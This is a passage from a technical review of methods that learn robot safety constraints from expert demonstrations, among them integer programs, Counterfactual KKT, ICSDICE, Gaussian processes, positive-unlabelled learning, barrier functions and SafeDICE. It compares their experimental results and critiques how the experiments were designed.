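In the 2019 tests, both learners received the demonstrations as safe trajectories and the lower-cost alternatives found by the hit-and-run sampler as unsafe ones. The program looked for boxes that fitted this evidence, and it counted a state as settled only if it was guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe. The network learned to predict whether a given state is safe. Chou and colleagues trained it ten times per test, from different random starting weights. They show its accuracy only in charts, so the table describes it in words.

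| Hidden constraint | Demonstrations | Integer program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped area | 6 | Exact, once it used three boxes | Misclassified some corners of the U |
| Diagonal area | 4 | Close fit with six boxes | About as accurate as the program |
| Position and tilt of a 7-joint arm's hand | 7, computed | No errors on settled states | Less accurate, and unsteady as demonstrations were added |
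| The same, with human demonstrators | 5 | Unsafe set slightly too large | Better than with the computed demonstrations |
| Rotation speeds of a quadcopter with 12 state dimensions | 2 | Exact | Further behind than on the arm |
| Position of a pushed block | 2 | No errors on settled states | Struggled |

The two methods nearly tied on the diagonal area for two reasons. The program could only approximate the diagonal strip, because no finite number of upright boxes can reproduce one, whereas the network could represent a slanted boundary. The robot could also move freely in two dimensions, which let the sampler find varied lower-cost trajectories that covered the strip well.

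The quadcopter's dynamics are much more restrictive, so the sampler found fewer trajectories and the network had less training data. The program could make up for this because Chou and colleagues had built into it the fact that the safe rotation speeds form a box. With the pushed block, the sampler could produce only long trajectories, and Chou and colleagues report that the network did not accurately model the rule that each of these contains at least one unsafe state.

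The demonstrators moved the arm in virtual reality, and their paths were not optimal. Chou and colleagues therefore treated a trajectory as unsafe only if its cost was less than 90 per cent of a demonstration's cost. Even so, the program at first inferred a limit on rotation about one axis, although the true constraint allowed any angle there. The fifth demonstration included angles near 180 degrees in both directions, which removed most of the error.

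They attribute the network's better result on this test to the demonstrators' inefficiency, which leaves more lower-cost trajectories to sample. However, the network trained on about 10,000 trajectories per demonstration in both arm tests, so any benefit must have come from more varied trajectories rather than a larger training set.

### Why the network was at a disadvantage

These results don't show that demonstrations work better than labels, because the network never received independent labels. Its unsafe examples were whole trajectories, which were unsafe only if the demonstrator was optimal or close enough to it. A simulator could have labelled each position of the block separately, and then the network would not have had to infer which state on a long trajectory was unsafe.

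The program was also given more information about the constraint. In the arm, quadcopter and block tests, the shape was fixed as a single box, so the program had to find only the box's edges (12 numbers for the arm and 6 for the quadcopter). The network had to learn the shape as well. A fairer comparison would have used ordinary classification to fit a single box to the same trajectories. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the program's lead came from its method rather than from being given the shape.

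The scoring also favoured the program, because Chou and colleagues measured accuracy only on states that the program had settled. Suppose a floor has 100 cells and the program settles 40 of them, all correctly. The network classifies 36 of those 40 correctly, and 50 of the other 60. Scored on the 40 settled cells, the program gets 100 per cent and the network 90 per cent. Over the whole floor, however, the network is right about 86 cells and the program leaves 60 unanswered. The program might still suit a cautious planner better, because it shows which 40 answers can be trusted, but a robot that treats the other 60 cells as forbidden may have no route left.

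Chou and colleagues separately report how much of the safe and unsafe sets the program was able to classify. They also calculated the program's accuracy as the share of states it marked safe that were truly safe, but the network's as the share of truly safe states that it marked safe. A network that calls everything safe would get a perfect score on the second measure and zero on the matching measure for unsafe states. Neither score gives the share of the network's "safe" answers that are wrong, which a planner relying on those answers needs.

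Finally, Chou and colleagues chose informative demonstrations for the main tests. This explains why so few were enough, but it probably doesn't explain the program's lead. In a version of the U-shaped test with 35 random demonstrations, the program's accuracy hardly changed. The network fell further behind on safe states, partly because the program had determined whether more of the floor was safe, so the test covered a larger area.

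The 2019 tests support the more limited conclusion that, when the evidence is ambiguous and the assumed shape is right, checking every constraint that fits the data is more reliable than training one network that fits it approximately. The networks were also very small, with a recurrent layer of 10 units in the two-dimensional tests and 20 in the arm tests.

### Recorded violations and imagined ones

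*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced ICSDICE, which learns from a fixed set of expert recordings and a fixed set of unconstrained ones, without running any new policies. It estimates patterns of behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert, and uses them to infer what the expert must have been forbidden to do.

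The lower-cost argument also applies to recorded behaviour. In each of Zhang and colleagues' five robot tasks, ICSDICE received 200,000 unconstrained transitions and 50,000 expert ones. A transition is one time step, with a state, an action and the next state. Under the true constraints, between 23 and 74 per cent of the unconstrained transitions were unsafe, or roughly 45,000 to 148,000 per task.

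Zhang and colleagues avoid these recordings with a method they call Counterfactual KKT. It generates its own evidence from the expert's recordings alone:

1. Fit a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, using the expert's transitions.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and make 64 altered copies by adding random noise to every action.
3. Run each altered copy through the fitted model, and run the expert's own actions through it from the same starting state.
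4. Add up the reward over the 24 steps, then add an estimate of the reward still to come.
5. Keep the altered runs whose total beats the expert's, and train the constraint network to give them a high average score, which means unsafe.

The estimate in step 4 prevents the method from counting a poor short cut as an improvement. Suppose the reward is minus the distance driven. The expert drives 2 metres and then has 5 metres left to the charger, so her total is −7. One altered run drives only 1.5 metres but ends 6 metres from the charger. Its total is −7.5, so the method discards it. Another run drives 2 metres and ends where the best safe route to the charger is 4.5 metres long. Its total is −6.5, so the method keeps it.

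A short lemma extends the lower-cost argument to such partial runs. If every step of the partial run were safe, the robot could follow it for 2 metres and then take the best safe route for the remaining 4.5 metres. This combined route would be better than the expert's, which is assumed to be the best safe route. So at least one step of the partial run breaks the constraint.

### How far the lemma holds in practice

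The lemma requires a globally optimal expert, exact dynamics and the exact value of the best safe continuation. Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly. In their mazes, for example, the expert paths may not have been optimal for the reward. They made the paths by having a controller follow the shortest route on a grid, but the reward penalised the distance from the goal at every step and the effort of each action.

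The estimate of future reward is also less accurate than the lemma assumes. If a run has no safe continuation, such as when a car can no longer stop before a wall, the exact value is minus infinity and the method would discard the run. But the estimate is fitted only to the expert's states, none of which lead to a crash. The method may therefore keep a run that has not yet hit anything and mark all of it unsafe. These errors would push the learned set towards the backward reachable tube.

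Zhang and colleagues checked the selection rule by applying the true constraints to the runs it had kept. On each of the five robot tasks, at least 92 per cent of these runs contained an unsafe state. The lemma proves only that at least one state in a run is unsafe, yet training raises the average score of the whole run. This mattered little on one task, where every state in the kept runs was unsafe, but on another about a quarter of the states were safe.

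These figures are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward test. In the robot tasks, the noise was so large that more than 60 per cent of the altered commands would hit the motors' input limit. Such violent movements may often break a constraint whether or not they earn more reward. Zhang and colleagues compared the kept runs with the unconstrained recordings, which contained fewer unsafe states. A comparison with the discarded runs would have shown how much the reward test contributes. The fitted model also predicted the states they checked, and it may be wrong about movements so unlike the expert's.

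The method's other part, its KKT penalty, is approximate. The exact conditions link all the steps of a trajectory. When Zhang and colleagues tried to train with them, the calculation failed on two tasks and the robots' rewards fell sharply on the rest. The final method therefore ignores the links between steps and treats each transition separately.

They also tested each part alone. One measure was the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen unsafe state higher than a randomly chosen safe one, where guessing would give 0.5. With only the imagined runs, the average was 0.78, but the network classified every transition in the unconstrained data as unsafe. With only the KKT conditions, the average was 0.56, and the network permitted too many transitions on four of the five tasks. With both, the average was 0.75, and the share of transitions the network permitted was much closer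 to the true share.

### Results in four mazes

In the maze tests, a robot with momentum had to reach a goal on a flat floor. Every method received about 30,000 expert transitions, and ICSDICE received another 7,000 that might include violations. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe sets as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

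| Maze | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.276 | 0.590 |
| Wide | 0.600 | 0.724 |
| Disk | 0.428 | 0.815 |
| Zigzag | about 0.40 | 0.698 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.707 |

Zhang and colleagues turned each network's scores into an unsafe set by marking the highest-scoring 15 per cent of positions as unsafe. This allows comparison between networks whose scores are on different scales. If the true unsafe area were also 15 per cent of the floor, an overlap of 0.707 would mean the method had found about 83 per cent of it, and 0.425 would mean about 60 per cent.

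But the rule tests only whether a method ranks positions in the right order, not whether it can tell how much of the floor is unsafe, which a robot in an unfamiliar building would have to know. The rule also limits the maximum score. If 10 per cent of a maze were unsafe, a method that ranked every position correctly would still mark 15 per cent as unsafe and get an overlap of only 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues also used the learned maps to plan routes. The robot spent between 14 and 21 per cent of its time steps in the true unsafe area with ICSDICE's maps, depending on the maze, and between 4 and 9 per cent with those from Counterfactual KKT. Some of this is due to the controller, since even with the true map the robot clipped corners and spent up to 6 per cent of its time in the unsafe area.

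A robot can avoid violations by staying still, so how often it reaches the goal also matters. Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable on this measure. In Wide, the robot reached the goal from an average of 17.7 of 20 starting points with Counterfactual KKT and 18.3 with ICSDICE. In Zigzag, the averages were 18.7 and 17.3 respectively. In Obstacle, the robot's reward with Counterfactual KKT was −55.6, close to the −58.2 it earned with the true map. Its reward with ICSDICE was higher, at −45.8, but it spent 17 per cent of its time in the unsafe area and probably gained the extra reward by cutting through it.

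### Results on five simulated robots

The robot tasks have between 11 and 27 state dimensions. The table gives the number of unsafe steps in a 1,000-step test run, averaged over ten training runs. The last column is for a version that was not given the reward formula.

| Robot | What the constraint forbids | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Counterfactual KKT, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
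| Ant_ls | Forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| BlockedAnt | Combined speed of four joints above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| BlockedHopper | Foot joint turned by more than 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker_ls | Forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the known reward, Counterfactual KKT reduced violations by between 34.6 per cent on HalfCheetah and 96.8 per cent on Ant_ls. It also earned more reward than ICSDICE on BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper, but less on the other three environments.

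The results varied a lot between training runs. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviations were 48.9 for Counterfactual KKT and 58.9 for ICSDICE. With ten runs each, the difference of 28.7 steps is about 1.2 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. On BlockedHopper, the difference is more than eight standard errors. The HalfCheetah result also depends on the length of the imagined runs. When Zhang and colleagues used 48 steps instead of 24, violations rose to 80.2, almost the same as with ICSDICE.

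Some of the improvement may come from extra caution. On all five tasks, the learned constraint permitted fewer of the unconstrained transitions than the true one did. On BlockedHopper, it permitted 24 per cent of them, while the true constraint permitted 45 per cent. It also ranked states poorly on that task. Given a random pair of one safe and one unsafe state, it gave the unsafe state the higher score only 60 per cent of the time.

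On HalfCheetah, by contrast, the ranking was 99 per cent correct, yet the robot still broke the constraint on 54 steps in 1,000. This is probably because of how Zhang and colleagues trained the robot's policy. They removed the transitions that the learned constraint classified as unsafe from the expert and unconstrained recordings, then trained the policy on the rest. This discourages unsafe behaviour but does not block it, so the number of violations depends on how well the training works as well as how good the constraint is.

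The policy training also limits the claim that the method needs no unsafe data. Counterfactual KKT learned the constraint from the expert's recordings alone, but the policies that produced the figures in the table were trained using the unconstrained recordings too. Zhang and colleagues kept this procedure to compare their method with ICSDICE on equal terms. An engineer with only the expert's recordings would need another way to obtain a policy, such as a planner, which was used in the mazes.

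### Knowing the reward instead of recording violations

ICSDICE had more recordings, but Counterfactual KKT had more information about the task. ICSDICE uses the rewards observed in its data. Counterfactual KKT has the reward formula, which it needs for two calculations. It calculates the rewards of unvisited states to evaluate imagined runs, and it calculates how the reward changes with small changes in the state or action to apply the KKT conditions.

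The last column of the robot table gives the results when Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward formula with a neural network trained to predict rewards. Violations increased on every task, and on BlockedAnt and HalfCheetah they were higher than with ICSDICE. A network can predict rewards accurately and still get their slopes wrong, and the KKT conditions depend on those slopes.

Training the network to match the slopes as well brought violations below ICSDICE's on all five tasks. But the correct slopes came from the true reward formula, so this only works for someone who has it. The comparison is therefore between a method that needs a reward formula and one that needs unsafe recordings. In a maze, "minus the distance to the goal" is easy to write down, so needing a formula instead of unsafe recordings is clearly a good trade. For a human driver with several unstated preferences, the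 formula may be harder to obtain than the recordings.

### Recovering one number from one demonstration

Zhang and colleagues also tested the case where the constraint's form is known except for one number. This version uses no imagined runs. It fits a dynamics model to a single expert trajectory, then finds the missing number by solving an integer program based on the KKT conditions.

For the swimmer and the quadcopter, the unknown number was the squared radius of a spherical obstacle whose centre the program knew. The quadcopter result was exact, at 64. For the swimmer, the program returned 0.0484 where the true value was 0.04, so it made the radius 0.22 instead of 0.20. For HalfCheetah and BlockedAnt, the unknown was the lowest permitted position, which was −3 in both cases. (BlockedAnt had a different constraint in the robot tests above.) ICSDICE searched for the same number with additional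 unconstrained trajectories:

| Robot | True limit | KKT program, one trajectory | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

On BlockedAnt, both methods are off by about 1, but in opposite directions. If the units are metres, the KKT program forbids nearly a metre of safe ground, while ICSDICE permits about as much unsafe ground, which is the more dangerous error.

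Zhang and colleagues link the BlockedAnt error to a demonstration that fits the KKT conditions poorly. The limit the program returns must hold for every recorded state, so this ant cannot have gone below about −2.05. The program wrongly treated this caution as a constraint, as with the driver who kept half a metre farther out than she had to.

### Independent labels at equal cost

Neither experiment included a classifier trained on independent labels. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) comes closer, because it compares barrier functions learned from safe demonstrations with those trained on labelled data. However, besides the demonstrations, the method needs the system's dynamics and a controller that can do the task but may be unsafe. A test that gave both approaches equal resources would have to count that controller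 as well as the demonstrations and labels, and such a test is harder to find.

Deciding how many labels should count as equal to one demonstration would be difficult. On the 25-cell grid, the first demonstration was worth at least eleven labels and the third was worth two, so the result would depend on how many of each the experimenters collected. The result would also depend on the source of the labels. If people provide them, minutes of work are a reasonable common measure, since a demonstration takes minutes too. If the robot has to enter a state to find out whether it is unsafe, the number of accidents matters more.

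The simulators that Zhang and colleagues used can label any state, so they could supply the labels for a first test, although the experiments used those labels only for scoring. The 50,000 expert transitions on each robot task came from 50 demonstrations. A researcher could train a classifier on 100 labelled states, then on 1,000 and 10,000, to find how many it needs to match the constraint learned from those demonstrations. The answer would probably depend on whether the labelled states were drawn at random from the simulator or from runs of an unsafe policy, so the test would have to report both.

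## How can optimality and labels be combined?

Training a classifier requires unsafe examples, which a careful expert never produces. If we assume she acts optimally, we can infer them from where she would have gone without the constraint. Several methods therefore infer labels from an expert's choices and train a flexible model on them, which avoids having to know the constraint's shape in advance. However, training treats inferred labels exactly like measured ones, so if the expert took a detour out of habit, the model learns an obstacle that does not exist. Other methods reduce this risk by adding real observations, or start from recordings of real violations.

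### Boundary points from optimality, shape from a flexible model

The KKT method of 2020 needs a formula for the hidden constraint, such as a set of boxes with unknown edges. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, avoid this by first extracting two facts that do not depend on the formula: where a demonstration presses against the boundary, and which way the boundary faces there. Their method has four steps:

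1. A linear program finds the time steps at which the hidden constraint must be binding, with the same zero-multiplier test that Qiu and colleagues use.
2. Another linear program sets the multiplier to 1 at all the binding points and solves for the constraint's gradient there.
3. Further programs check whether any other direction would also satisfy the KKT conditions. If one would, the method discards the point.
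4. The method fits a Gaussian process that equals zero at the remaining points and has the gradients found there.

In the 10-metre detour example, the door is at (0, 0), the charger is at (8, 0) and the expert's turning point is at (4, 3). Moving the turning point directly away from the straight line from door to charger lengthens the path fastest, by 1.2 metres per metre moved, so the gradient of the cost is (0, 1.2). If the robot has no other active limits, only a nonzero hidden multiplier can cancel this gradient, so the turning point must be on the boundary.

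With the multiplier set to 1, the constraint's gradient must be (0, −1.2). The true constraint in that example was θ − y ≤ 0, whose gradient is (0, −1), so the program's gradient has the right direction but the wrong length. Chou and colleagues prove that the solutions always include a gradient with the correct direction. Its length affects only how quickly the function changes near the boundary.

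The third step applies to points where a known limit is also active. For example, if the robot is turning as sharply as it can, the turning limit could balance part of the slope, so several directions might fit. In the car experiment below, this happened mostly just before the car reached the boundary or just after it left.

The Gaussian process can fit zeros and gradients together because the derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process. Training adds a penalty if the model classifies a demonstrated state as unsafe, or as too close to unsafe given the model's uncertainty.

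The experiments compared this with two alternatives. One was the 2020 method with boxes. The other was a neural network trained on the same boundary points and gradients. Each cell gives the percentage of states wrongly classified as safe, then the percentage wrongly classified as unsafe:

| Hidden constraint | Demonstrations | Gaussian process | Gaussian process with margin | Boxes | Neural network |
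|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, height limit on hilly ground | 9 | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 15.6 / 0 |
| Quadcopter, two boxes | 24 | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.19 / 86.6 | 0 / 0 | 10.9 / 0 |
| Quadcopter, tree | 25 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0 |
| Arm with three joints, irregular obstacle | 50 | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.2 |

The box method was perfect when the obstacle consisted of two boxes and the program was given this information. It ran out of time on the other three constraints, after one hour for the car, two for the tree and six for the arm. The neural network had the same evidence as the Gaussian process, so its errors come from the model, not the evidence. With only about 100 boundary points, it failed to fit the gradients and classified nearly everything as safe.

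Most of the Gaussian process's errors were inside obstacles or on stretches of boundary that no demonstration had touched. In the "margin" column, a state counts as safe only if it remains safe after adding two standard deviations to the model's estimate. This almost eliminates false-safe errors, but it forbids most of the car's map, which is close to forbidding everything not demonstrated.

A planner can use the uncertainty less crudely by calculating the probability that a whole trajectory is safe. It can do this because the Gaussian process includes correlations between nearby states, which tend to be safe or unsafe together. Chou and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.9. The five plans they show for the car and the six for the quadcopter near the tree all obeyed the true constraint.

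This method assumes smoothness instead of a particular shape, but it keeps all the assumptions about the expert. She must be exactly locally optimal for a known cost, with known dynamics. If she turned at (4, 3) out of habit, the first program would still find an unexplained slope of 1.2 and report a boundary. The model's uncertainty would not reveal the mistake, because a Gaussian process is most certain close to its data. The mistake would become apparent only if another demonstration crossed the false boundary, because the model could not then fit both recordings.

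### Better trajectories as suspects

Peng and Billard use a looser version of the optimality argument. Their positive-unlabelled method needs the reward and a simulator, but no formula for the dynamics. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current learned constraint, and run it from the starting point of each demonstration.
2. Keep the runs that earn more than the matching demonstration.
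3. Mark the states in these runs that are far from every demonstration as unsafe.
4. Train a neural network to separate these states from the demonstrated ones.

For the third step, the method gives each state s in the remaining runs a score, which is its average distance to the k nearest demonstrated states:

S(s) = (1/k) Σ dist(s, s′).

The state becomes an unsafe example if S(s) is above a threshold d. Both position tasks described below used k = 1, so S(s) was the distance to the nearest demonstrated state. The method adds one more state from each run, the one closest to the unsafe examples already found, because the true boundary may be nearer to the demonstrations than d.

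The network's output ζ(s) is between 0 and 1, and a state counts as safe if it is above 0.5. Training minimises the standard cross-entropy loss,

−(1/(N + M)) [Σ log ζ(sᵢ) + Σ log(1 − ζ(sⱼ))],

where the first sum covers N demonstrated states and the second covers M unsafe examples. The remaining states in the policy's runs get no label, which is why the method counts as positive-unlabelled learning.

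Optimality shows only that a better run contains at least one unsafe state. The distance rule then guesses which states those are, and the guess depends heavily on d. In the room, a point on the straight path x metres from the door is 0.6x metres from the expert's detour, up to the midpoint, where the distance reaches 2.4 metres. The threshold therefore determines how much of the 8-metre path the rule marks as unsafe:

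- With d = 0.6 metres, it marks the middle 6 metres.
- With d = 1.2 metres, it marks the middle 4 metres.
- With d = 1.8 metres, it marks the middle 2 metres.
- With d above 2.4 metres, it marks nothing.

If the stairwell covers the middle 2 metres, 1.8 is exactly right, but nothing in the recording shows this. Peng and Billard acknowledge that choosing the threshold can be tricky. They describe it as the user's belief about the size of the unsafe region. When they tested several values, they found that performance depended relatively strongly on the threshold.

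An earlier version of the method, described in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024), handled the unlabelled states differently. It trained a network to tell demonstrated states from the policy's states, then lowered the cut-off for "safe" from 0.5 to 0.5f, where f is the fraction of safe states in the data that come from demonstrations. If f is 0.5, a safe state should score about 0.5 and an unsafe one about 0, so a cut-off of 0.25 separates them.

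This works only if the expert and the policy divide their time over the safe floor in the same proportions. They don't in the room, because the expert spends most of her trip on a detour that the policy never takes. The distance rule does not need this assumption.

Both versions keep unsafe examples from earlier rounds because the policy stops producing data in an area once it learns to avoid it. Without those examples, later training can make the area count as safe again.

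The distance-based version was tested in four simulated environments:

- *Position in two dimensions.* From four demonstrations, the method learned an obstacle made of two ellipses, and the final policy almost never entered it.
- *Position in three dimensions.* Ten demonstrations showed a robot hand moving around tall cylinders. The method found 94 per cent of the unsafe space, and the policy broke the constraint on 0.5 per cent of steps.
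- *Speed.* Thirty demonstrations obeyed stricter speed limits than the robot's own. The overlap between the learned and true unsafe sets was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. The policy broke the limits on 3.5 per cent of steps, compared with 28.1 per cent.
- *A running robot with 18 state dimensions.* The method achieved the highest overlap of the four methods tested, but only the second-lowest rate of violations.

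The cylinder results also show that the method can be cautious, since only 48 per cent of the space it marked as unsafe was unsafe. A variant that used a different kind of robot controller found 99.9 per cent of the unsafe space, but only 42 per cent of the space it marked was unsafe. For the running robot, Peng and Billard set the threshold by guessing that about 80 per cent of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were unsafe, which is strong prior knowledge.

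The method still assumes that the reward is known and that the expert is within δ of the best safe return. To allow for δ, it keeps a run if (1 − δ) times the run's return is at least the demonstration's return. This works for positive returns, but in the cylinder task the reward was minus the distance travelled, and δ was 0.03. Taken literally, the formula would also keep runs up to 3 per cent longer than the demonstration, although optimality gives no reason to suspect that these longer runs are unsafe.

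False labels are hard to notice here. Most unsafe examples lie at least d from every demonstration, so the network can usually fit both groups well even if half the unsafe examples are wrong. Low training error is therefore no evidence that the labels are right. The memory also keeps false examples from early rounds, but a new demonstration that passes through the false obstacle would contradict them, as it would for the Gaussian process.

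### Inferred labels for a barrier function

The inferred constraint can also supply every label for training a control barrier function. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, from October 2025, does this for an expert who follows a known reference controller except where safety requires a different action. The reference controller can do the task but ignores safety, so in the room it would drive the robot straight at the charger.

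In each round of training, a constraint network first labels states from runs of the reference controller. The program then trains a barrier function on these labels, with a loss similar to that of Dai and colleagues, and uses this function to filter the reference controller's actions. Finally, it updates the constraint network to output 1 at states from the filtered runs and −1 at the expert's states, with a squared penalty for missing either target.

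Many states appear in both sets, so the network's best output for them lies between the target values for the two sets. If the sets are equally large and the filtered controller visits a state r times as often as the expert, the output with the lowest loss is (r − 1)/(r + 1), which is 0 when both visit it equally often. In the experiments on two of the four simulated systems, a state was labelled unsafe when the output was at least 0.6, which corresponds to r = 4. A safe state can therefore be labelled unsafe if the expert visits it much less often than the filtered controller does.

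The experiments also trained a barrier function on the same kind of simulated runs with *true* safety labels. This comparison isolates the effect of inferring the labels. The table gives the percentage of runs that collided, then the percentage that reached the goal:

| System | Inferred labels | True labels | Method of Lindemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that follows velocity commands instantly | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 | 0 / 9.8 |
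| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Car that can only steer | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadcopter | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0 |

Inferred labels were about as good as true ones for the pendulum and nearly as good for the car. On the quadcopter, they led to about eleven times as many collisions. Part of that gap comes from a shortcut used to save training time. It leaves the barrier function until the last round and uses a coarse search over actions before then. Without the shortcut, the quadcopter collided in 9.3 per cent of runs, still six times the rate with true labels.

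The method of Lindemann and colleagues did much worse on three of the four systems. It does not use a reference controller, so it has less information about which places the expert deliberately avoided.

These tests favoured inference, because the simulated experts were designed to avoid failure and the learner had the right reference controller for their tasks. If a person departs from the reference controller for a reason other than safety, the filtered controller may visit an area of safe floor that she does not, and the method then learns to forbid that area. The method therefore still assumes a form of optimality, in which the expert departs from the reference controller only for safety.

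Ideally, the inferred set matches the backward reachable tube, the set that a barrier function needs to exclude. But a barrier function can satisfy its training conditions for the wrong set, so good training results don't show that the labels are correct. Performance was also highly sensitive to the cut-off. The paper recommends trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. If performance is measured by counting collisions, those collisions have to be identified, so the tuning already uses a few true labels.

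### Correcting the inference while the robot works

In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020), the robot starts with every constraint that fits the demonstrations as a candidate, and removes candidates when its sensors contradict them.

Their algorithm assumes that the unsafe set is a union of boxes with unknown edges, so each candidate is a list of numbers. It finds the largest block of candidates that all satisfy the KKT conditions, removes this block from the search, and repeats until no such candidates are left. For unions of boxes, this search always finishes and misses no candidate that satisfies the conditions. The algorithm then treats all the candidates it found as equally likely.

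Suppose the demonstrations show that the stairwell starts at the left wall and ends somewhere between 2 and 4 metres from it. A route 3.5 metres from the wall is safe for three quarters of the candidate edge positions, so the planner gives it a 75 per cent chance of being safe. If a sensor then detects solid floor at 3 metres, the edge must be between 2 and 3 metres, and the route is certainly safe. If it detects a drop at 3 metres, the chance falls to 50 per cent.

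Less precise sensors can also contribute. When a robot arm bumps into something, the strain on its joints shows that the arm is touching an obstacle somewhere beyond a certain joint, but not exactly where. This is the same kind of evidence as a rejected trajectory, and the algorithm keeps every candidate that makes at least one point on the arm beyond that joint unsafe.

Chou and colleagues tested the approach in three simulations:

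- *A quadcopter with an uncertain load.* One demonstration left both the size of an obstacle and the limit on motor commands uncertain. The robot broke the constraint 0.54 times per task on average. A planner that sampled possible constraints and tried to obey them all averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only the states proved unsafe averaged 9.10.
- *A seven-joint arm beside a shelf.* With two demonstrations, the arm reached its goal after 8.2 radians of joint movement. Without the demonstrations and the assumption of boxes, it needed 18.2, because it had to find the shelf by bumping into it.
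- *A quadcopter in a maze.* Five demonstrations revealed five obstacles but little about their size. With a laser scanner, the robot completed the task at an average cost of 1.28. A planner that used only space proved safe in advance had a cost of 6.29.

In both quadcopter tests, the experimenters drew the true constraint at random from the candidates that fitted the demonstrations. The true constraint was therefore always among the candidates, so the tests could not show what happens when it is missing.

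The arm test did include such a case. While swinging around the shelf, the arm hit a box that no demonstration had revealed. No single box could explain the demonstrations, the collision and the free space the arm had already crossed, so no candidates remained. This exposed the false assumption that the constraint was a single box, but only after a collision. The program then allowed two boxes, and the arm reached its goal.

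### Which states are worth labelling

The value of a label depends on how far the candidates disagree about the state. If a fraction p of equally likely candidates make the state unsafe, a correct label provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For the stairwell whose edge is between 2 and 4 metres from the wall, a label at 3 metres provides 1 bit, because half of the candidates make that point unsafe. At 3.5 metres the figure is 0.81 bits, and at 3.9 metres it is 0.29. Labels at 1 metre or 5 metres provide nothing, because all the candidates already agree about those points.

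This is why a few labels can be so informative after a demonstration. The demonstration settles most of the floor, as on the 25-cell grid, where it left only two cells open, and labels can then be used for the cells that optimality can't settle. Qiu and colleagues' method uses the same principle to choose new demonstrations. The principle also keeps planning manageable for the adaptive robot. If its list of candidates is right, only an observation at a disputed state can change its plan, so the program can prepare alternative routes for those states in advance.

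However, the calculation assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates. If it is not, the important labels are those on states where the candidates agree, because only they can show that every candidate is wrong. Suppose that the floor in the grid example is safe everywhere and the expert took the detour out of habit. One safe label on the fourth square would refute the inference from the recording that singled out that square. The other recording left all seven squares in doubt, so refuting the inference from it would take seven safe labels.

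A robot that plans well will rarely collect such labels by itself, because it avoids places that every candidate constraint classifies as unsafe. A laser scanner may be able to scan these places from outside. Otherwise, someone has to check them without sending the robot in.

The check can be small. If 10 per cent of the inferred unsafe labels are false, checking 29 of them at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. In Peng and Billard's cylinder task, where about half of the forbidden space was safe, checking five forbidden positions would have had about a 97 per cent chance of revealing an error. The check can't show why the labels are wrong, but a high error rate would be a good reason to raise the distance threshold or question the assumed reward.

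### Starting from recorded violations

Companies often have recordings of things going wrong, such as footage from cars that crashed or messages that users reported. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines a small set of such recordings with a large unlabelled set that mixes good and bad behaviour. It subtracts the bad part of the mixture and tries to imitate the good part, without needing a reward function.

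Write U for how often the unlabelled runs visit each state and action, N for the same frequencies in the recorded violations, and P for those in the good runs. If a fraction α of the unlabelled behaviour is bad, then U = (1 − α)P + αN, and therefore

P = (U − αN)/(1 − α).

α is unknown, so the method uses the smallest value of U/N over all states and actions. This is the largest value that leaves no frequency negative after the subtraction.

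Suppose robots spend their time in three places: the doorway, the edge of the stairwell and a safe detour. The table shows how the subtraction works when α is 0.4:

| | Doorway | Stairwell edge | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled runs (U) | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Recorded violations (N) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| U/N | 1 | 0.4 | no limit |
| Recovered good behaviour (P) | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The smallest ratio is 0.4, which is the true α. Every recorded violation passed through the doorway, but the calculation keeps it and removes the stairwell edge. A classifier that marked every state in a bad run as unsafe would have blocked the doorway.

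This works if some behaviour is common in bad runs and almost never occurs in good runs. Let ε be the smallest value of P/N, which is zero in the example. Jang and colleagues state that the error in the recovered frequencies is at most ε/(1 + ε). Their proof contains a sign error. The corrected bound is ε, which is nearly equal to theirs when ε is small.

In practice, a classifier estimates the ratios and a neural network learns to imitate the recovered behaviour. On five simulated tasks, SafeDICE's policies broke the constraint less often than those from four other methods, including plain imitation of the unlabelled runs. On one of these tasks, which used a walking robot, the experimenters reduced the number of labelled violations available to all the methods from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, and SafeDICE's lead over the others grew.

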